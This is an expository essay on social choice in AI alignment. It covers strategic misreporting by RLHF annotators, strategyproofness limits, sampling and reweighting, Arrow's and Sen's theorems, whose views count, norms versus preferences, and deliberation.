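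The lie can hurt the annotator who tells it if optimisation is weak. If the developer turns the rewards directly into probabilities, one annotator's lie raises A's share of the answers only from 38 to 41 per cent, while C's rises from 11 to 18. An annotator who liked B nearly as much as A would have done better to tell the truth. Lying doesn't always hurt the majority either, since this lie helps A, which most of these voters prefer to each of the other options.

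Learning a separate reward for each annotator doesn't remove the incentive. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with two annotators and two responses. We can think of the features as detail and friendliness:

| Response | Detail | Friendliness | Value to the first annotator | Value to the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
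| a | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| b | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The first annotator cares only about detail and the second only about friendliness. If both are honest, response a wins with a total value of 1, against 0.75 for response b. But the first annotator can pretend to dislike friendliness as much as they like detail, by choosing the less friendly response whenever two responses are equally detailed. The annotators' weights on friendliness then cancel out and response b wins, which raises the first annotator's value from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the second's from 0.5 to 0.

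People can also exaggerate without reversing any preference. Someone who slightly prefers x can choose it every time instead of a little more than half the time, and the fitted model will infer a strong preference.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one strategic annotator can ruin the result in the worst case, no matter how many others are honest. A strategyproof method, under which no annotator can gain by lying, would prevent this, but with k annotators no such method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable average utility. They prove this limit by treating the method as a voting rule and applying the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options.

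Random dictatorship shows how the loss arises, because it never picks a shared second choice. If ten people each have a different favourite, worth 1 to them and 0 to the others, random dictatorship gives an average utility of 0.1. A compromise worth 0.99 to everyone would give 0.99.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* describes a less drastic method for cases where each query has only two possible answers. The method takes a separate majority vote on each query and counts only which answer each person prefers, so exaggerating has no effect. The drawback, as in any majority vote, is that the result ignores how strongly people feel.

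Kleine Buening and colleagues' own method accepts a small incentive to lie in return for a better result. It fits each annotator's weights separately, takes the median weight for each feature, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case value, given the uncertainty in those estimates. Someone whose weight is already above the median gains nothing by reporting an even higher one. The method needs policies that can adjust each feature's average level independently of the others, which may be impossible for features such as length and detail. With d features and n comparisons from each of k annotators, the incentive to lie shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), and the loss in average utility is of order

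$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

apart from logarithmic factors and a measure of how well the comparisons cover the possible policies.

Adding annotators reduces the first term but increases the second. For the two to be equal, each of k annotators would have to label about k³ pairs, which is a million each for 100 annotators. Participants in Collective Constitutional AI cast about 38 votes each. The proof also relies on the median weight being close to the average, which may not be true when a minority feels strongly. If 90 per cent of people don't care about a feature and 10 per cent need it, the median weight is zero.

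Other researchers have proposed paying annotators in ways that reward honesty, but Kleine Buening and colleagues think this is often impractical. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) notes that methods for adjusting each worker's weight as answers arrive mostly assume that workers are truthful.

These results show what people could gain by lying, not how often annotators lie. A contractor who labels anonymous responses for an hourly wage has little reason to lie, but participants in a public consultation have more, because they know their answers will shape a product they may use.

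Agents that negotiate for people create further ways to gain influence. In 5,947 simulated budget discussions, Anthis and colleagues varied the instructions that personas gave their agents and measured how close each final budget came to what the persona wanted. Agents had more influence if they wrote longer messages, cooperated less or spoke later. Telling an agent to exaggerate its persona's preferred figures gave it more influence than giving no figures, but stating them honestly gave it even more. Influence also depended on the underlying model. Of the five tested, Claude Opus 5 had the most and Mistral Large the least. Two people with the same views could therefore have unequal influence if they used different companies' agents.

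Some people have no preference to report, so their answers are neither honest nor dishonest. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that this is often true of annotators, and that researchers can test for a real preference by checking whether a person's answers are consistent. If people without a preference choose at random, they pull every vote share towards one half, which shrinks the differences between options without reversing them. If they tend to pick the longer or first answer, they add an error that more data won't remove.

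### Which failures can be repaired

Random sampling is the assumption that fails most seriously on this evidence. Standard annotation doesn't attempt it, and the two projects that asked the public about a model's behaviour excluded people who knew nothing about generative AI or couldn't read English. Prediction errors can be just as damaging, but a developer can detect them by asking some of the people whose answers the model predicted, whereas it can't check the answers of people it can't reach.

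Recruiting to match the population helps with the characteristics that recruiters measure. Huang and colleagues matched four characteristics but didn't train another model on an unbalanced sample, so we don't know how much the matching changed the principles or the model.

Reweighting can correct an unbalanced sample afterwards, but it makes the results less precise. If a group makes up 20 per cent of the population but only 5 per cent of a sample of 1,000, each of its 50 members has to count four times. The weighted result is then about as precise as one from a balanced sample of 680. Weighting also assumes that the 50 who answered resemble the group's members who didn't, and it can't help a group with nobody in the sample. For example, it can't correct for the people whom the screening questions removed from Collective Constitutional AI, unless people of the same age, gender and income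 who passed the screen happened to share their views.

A developer can also combine predictions with real answers. A standard method in survey statistics is to predict everyone's answer, ask a random sample for their real answers, and correct the overall prediction by the average error in that sample. In the example where the model predicted 54 per cent support, the average overestimate in the sample would be about 14 percentage points, so the corrected figure would be close to 40.

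The correction removes the systematic error, but it doesn't make the real answers much more informative. With the error rates in the example, 1,000 real answers plus unlimited predictions are about as precise as 1,200 real answers alone. Giving the predictions less weight raises that equivalent to about 1,530. A better model would raise it further, but the people who give the real answers would still have to be a random sample.

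## Whether preferences should be aggregated at all

Even if a developer had honest answers from a random sample of the right people, some critics would still object to combining those answers. The broadest objection is that there is no fair way to do so.

### Two impossibility theorems

In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) uses Arrow's theorem to argue that no single voting rule can align a model with everyone while treating all annotators equally. Different rules can pick different winners, as they did for the opening section's 23 voters, so two companies could train different models even if their annotators have the same preferences.

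Mishra's other argument uses a theorem by Amartya Sen about private matters. Sen thought you should be able to have pink walls even if most of the community would prefer them white. Suppose we want a rule that gives at least two people the final say over one private matter each, and that never chooses an option if everyone prefers another. Sen proved that no rule can do both for every set of preferences people might have.

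For example, a chatbot could write explicit fiction for Anna only, for Ben only or for neither. Anna disapproves of it but would rather read it herself than let Ben have it, so she ranks the options neither, Anna only, Ben only. Ben would most like to see Anna loosen up, and ranks them Anna only, Ben only, neither. Anna's say over her own account rules out "Anna only", because she prefers "neither". Ben's say over his rules out "neither", because he prefers "Ben only". But both of them prefer "Anna only" to "Ben only", so no option is left. (Mishra's own example has two annotators ranking statements about a political party. The printed rankings don't conflict, but they do if we give the second annotator a ranking like Ben's.)

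The theorems show that every rule fails for some conceivable preferences, but real people may not have those preferences. If Anna and Ben each cared only about their own account, for example, letting each of them decide about their own would satisfy both of Sen's conditions. The theorems therefore don't support Mishra's conclusion that any system built with RLHF will be "misaligned with every user in some dimension".

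Qiu's theorems show that more data wouldn't remove the conflict. Relaxing one of the premises can. Arrow considered only rules that use rankings. A rule that orders outputs by average utility never produces a cycle or reverses a unanimous preference, has no dictator, and compares A with B using only people's utilities for A and B. It can also be easy to calculate, since *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proves that maximising welfare is a linear optimisation problem when utilities are linear. The hard part is comparing one person's utility with another's. Choosing a lottery over outputs or a slate of them relaxes a different premise, that a single output must win.

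Mishra proposes building narrower systems for particular groups or tasks. This makes agreement more likely, but it doesn't help outsiders whom the system affects. Mishra also wants companies to publish their voting rules. That would be useful even if universal alignment were possible, because a company can't claim that its rule is the only democratic one.

### Decisions that come before the vote

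In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Seth Baum argues that designers can use voting but must still make ethical choices of their own. They must first decide whose views count (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement) and how to combine them (aggregation). A vote can't settle these questions, because whoever sets it up must already have answered them. Women first gained the vote in the United States, for instance, when men voted to give it to them.

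One of Baum's examples is a driverless car that can either travel fast, which suits its occupants, or save energy, which is better for almost everyone else. If the car learns only from its occupants, nobody else's preferences count. Measurement is also a problem, because an environmentalist who drives fast will teach the car to favour speed if it learns from their driving, but to save energy if it learns from their answers to a questionnaire. Baum cites a review of 41 studies on how much people discount future gains and losses, in which the rates ranged from −6 per cent (the future matters more than the present) to infinity (the future doesn't matter at all). Much of the variation seems to come from how researchers measured the rates.

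The methods in earlier sections leave different amounts of this to designers:

| Method | Whose views count | How it measures them | How it combines them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF | Annotators the developer hires | Choices between sampled responses | Roughly Borda's rule, as a by-product of fitting |
| Collective Constitutional AI | US adults who passed a screening on AI | Votes on statements that moderators kept | A published score based on agreement in two groups |
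| Generative social choice | Whoever the organisers recruit | Written answers and predicted ratings | An explicit standard of representation |
| Proportional veto core | A population the designer specifies | People's least favourite statements | Vetoes in proportion to numbers, given a distribution the designer chooses |

Apart from ordinary RLHF, these methods are explicit about how they combine views, but much less explicit about standing, meaning whose views count. Collective Constitutional AI, for example, surveyed only adults, although Baum notes that about a quarter of humanity is under 15. None of the trials gave a vote to animals or future generations.

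RLHF also gives more influence to people who answer more questions. If a developer pools all the comparisons, an annotator who labels 1,000 pairs counts ten times as much as one who labels 100. Baum's extreme example is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from the people who wrote to it and soon repeated obscenities that a vocal minority had taught it. If AI systems ever had votes, someone could outvote everyone else by copying one system many times. The weights that discount near-identical options would not prevent this, because they don't apply to voters.

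Baum concedes that developers who pick an ethical theory instead of holding a vote face similar choices. A utilitarian must also decide whether to count future generations. The objection is therefore not a reason to abandon votes, and Baum recommends focusing on these choices instead of on whether to use social choice. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, likewise argue that aggregating people's views only moves the moral decisions elsewhere and often hides them. A developer could make the choice of population more visible by running the same rule on several defensible populations and publishing any differences in the results.

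### Norms in place of preferences

The strongest theoretical argument for aggregating preferences is a theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955. Suppose that everyone maximises expected utility and has the same beliefs, and that an AI system also maximises expected utility and prefers x to y whenever everyone else does. Then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x)$$

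Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject the premise that people have such utility functions. Someone might be unable to rank a career in music against one in law, for example, without thinking them equally good. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, so a preference is evidence of what someone values, and sometimes poor evidence. *Justice After Identity* (2026) similarly treats preferences as evidence for alignment but not as its final standard.

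Whether preferences should be aggregated depends largely on what annotators think they are being asked. Suppose a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a model that can write copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Their answers show what they would enjoy, but not whether they think the model should write such stories, all things considered. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that copyright holders might deserve a veto here. None of the rules in earlier sections would give them one on the basis of their claim. If copyright holders are 2 per cent of the population, the proportional veto core lets them block an option only if they all prefer more than 98 per cent of the model's output to it.

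Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think AI systems should instead follow norms suited to their roles, which the people affected would negotiate. A driverless car should follow the rules of the road. A good assistant should respect its user's values, admit when it doesn't know what the user wants, and refuse to harm others. They point out that RLHF already works partly like this, because annotators usually judge whether a response is helpful or harmless, not whether they personally like it.

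They also argue that maximising everyone's aggregate preferences would be computationally intractable, and that no company has an incentive to build a system that does so impartially. This is a good argument against putting one AI in charge of the economy, but a weaker one against holding a vote on how a chatbot should answer.

The philosopher Iason Gabriel argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that the task is to find fair principles that people can endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to discover the true moral principles. In *A Matter of Principle* (2025), Gabriel and Geoff Keeling apply this view to two common goals for AI: following human intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless. They argue that both goals give too little guidance when a system affects several parties, and that neither explains why those parties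 should accept what the system does. They hold that the right principles are those that result from a fair process, because a developer can justify them to everyone affected.

One possible process is the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which people choose principles without knowing what position they will hold. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* notes that the public can evaluate principles more easily than a dataset of individual choices. But a fair process can also lead back to aggregation. Harsanyi used a similar veil to argue for weighting everyone equally in the sum above, which means maximising average utility.

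Someone who favours aggregation can accept most of this criticism. People disagree about norms too, so a group that can't reach agreement still needs a way to choose among them, and its members can vote on principles as easily as on responses. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves cite Collective Constitutional AI as a step in the right direction and list social choice among the theories to build on. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), which also calls for principles that people could agree on, defines mutual benefit in terms of preferences or welfare, "perhaps aggregated in some nonstandard way".

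Methods that maximize average satisfaction can't guarantee that every decision is justifiable to each person, because a high average can include a serious loss to someone. The veto core comes closer, but it depends on how many people object, not on whether their reasons are good. Giving copyright holders extra weight, for example, would help them, but someone would first have to decide that their claim deserves it, which is again a question of standing.

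Norms also have problems. *Bringing AI participation down to scale* points out that a list of agreed principles doesn't settle when a system has upheld one, or what to do when two conflict. Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, adds that societies keep changing their norms, so a fixed constitution goes out of date. For cases where people can't agree on norms, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using the norms those people would hypothetically agree on. A developer would then have to predict that agreement, which carries the same risk of bias as predicting votes.

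### Opinions before and after discussion

People can also change their minds when they talk to each other. In the Habermas machine's weekly sessions, for example, support for a smaller prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent. If the later figure is the right one to use, a poll taken beforehand is off by 15 points, which is three times the margin of error of a random sample of 738 people. A larger sample wouldn't correct this error.

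Either figure gives the same majority, but the opponents would have less power to block a statement under a proportional veto. Their share of the group falls from 40 to 25 per cent, so they must prefer more than 75 per cent of the alternatives to the statement, up from 60 per cent. These results come from one system in one country, so we can't infer from them how far discussion would change opinions about a chatbot's behaviour.

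They also don't show that the later opinions are better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish learning something new from drifting into a preference or adapting to bad conditions, and only learning makes a preference better informed. Seth Baum doubts that group deliberation tends to improve people's views, because groups are prone to groupthink and favour their own members. Someone reflecting alone can also reach conclusions that most people would find terrible. Baum's example is the philosopher David Benatar, who argued that it is wrong to have children.

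Deliberation is compatible with voting, since people can talk first and vote afterwards. A random sample can then estimate what the whole population would think after similar discussions. The sample has to be larger than if people voted without talking, because members of the same group influence each other. For a margin of error of 5 points with 95 per cent confidence, 738 randomly formed groups are always enough. With five people per group, that is 3,690 people, although fewer would do if members still disagreed after talking.

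Simulating the discussions with language models would be cheaper than holding them. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) reports that these models still fall short of standards for deliberation and representation on contested ethical questions. It also notes that Habermas wanted actual discussion with the people affected.

### What would count for or against the sceptics

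Researchers could test how much Mishra's argument matters in practice by collecting complete rankings of chatbot responses from real people and applying several voting rules to each set. If the rules usually chose the same response, it would matter little that no rule is uniquely democratic. Frequent cycles, or frequent conflicts over what other people's chatbots may say, would support Mishra's argument.

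To test the case for deliberation, researchers would need to randomly assign people to several separate panels and a control group that doesn't talk. If the panels' opinions all moved in the same direction and the control group's didn't, that would suggest that a snapshot of initial opinions misses something. If the panels moved in different directions, their conclusions would have no obvious advantage over the original opinions.

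A developer could also train one model on people's comparisons and another on principles that the same people had negotiated. Other people, including some who disagreed with the principles, would then judge both models. If they found the model trained on principles easier to accept, that would support Zhi-Xuan and colleagues and Gabriel and Keeling. If they saw no difference, there would be less reason to replace comparisons with negotiated principles.

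An experiment can show how much the outcome depends on who has standing, but not who ought to have it. Researchers could add teenagers or people from other countries to a survey and see whether the chosen principles changed. They can't survey animals or future generations, so someone else would have to guess how those groups would vote.
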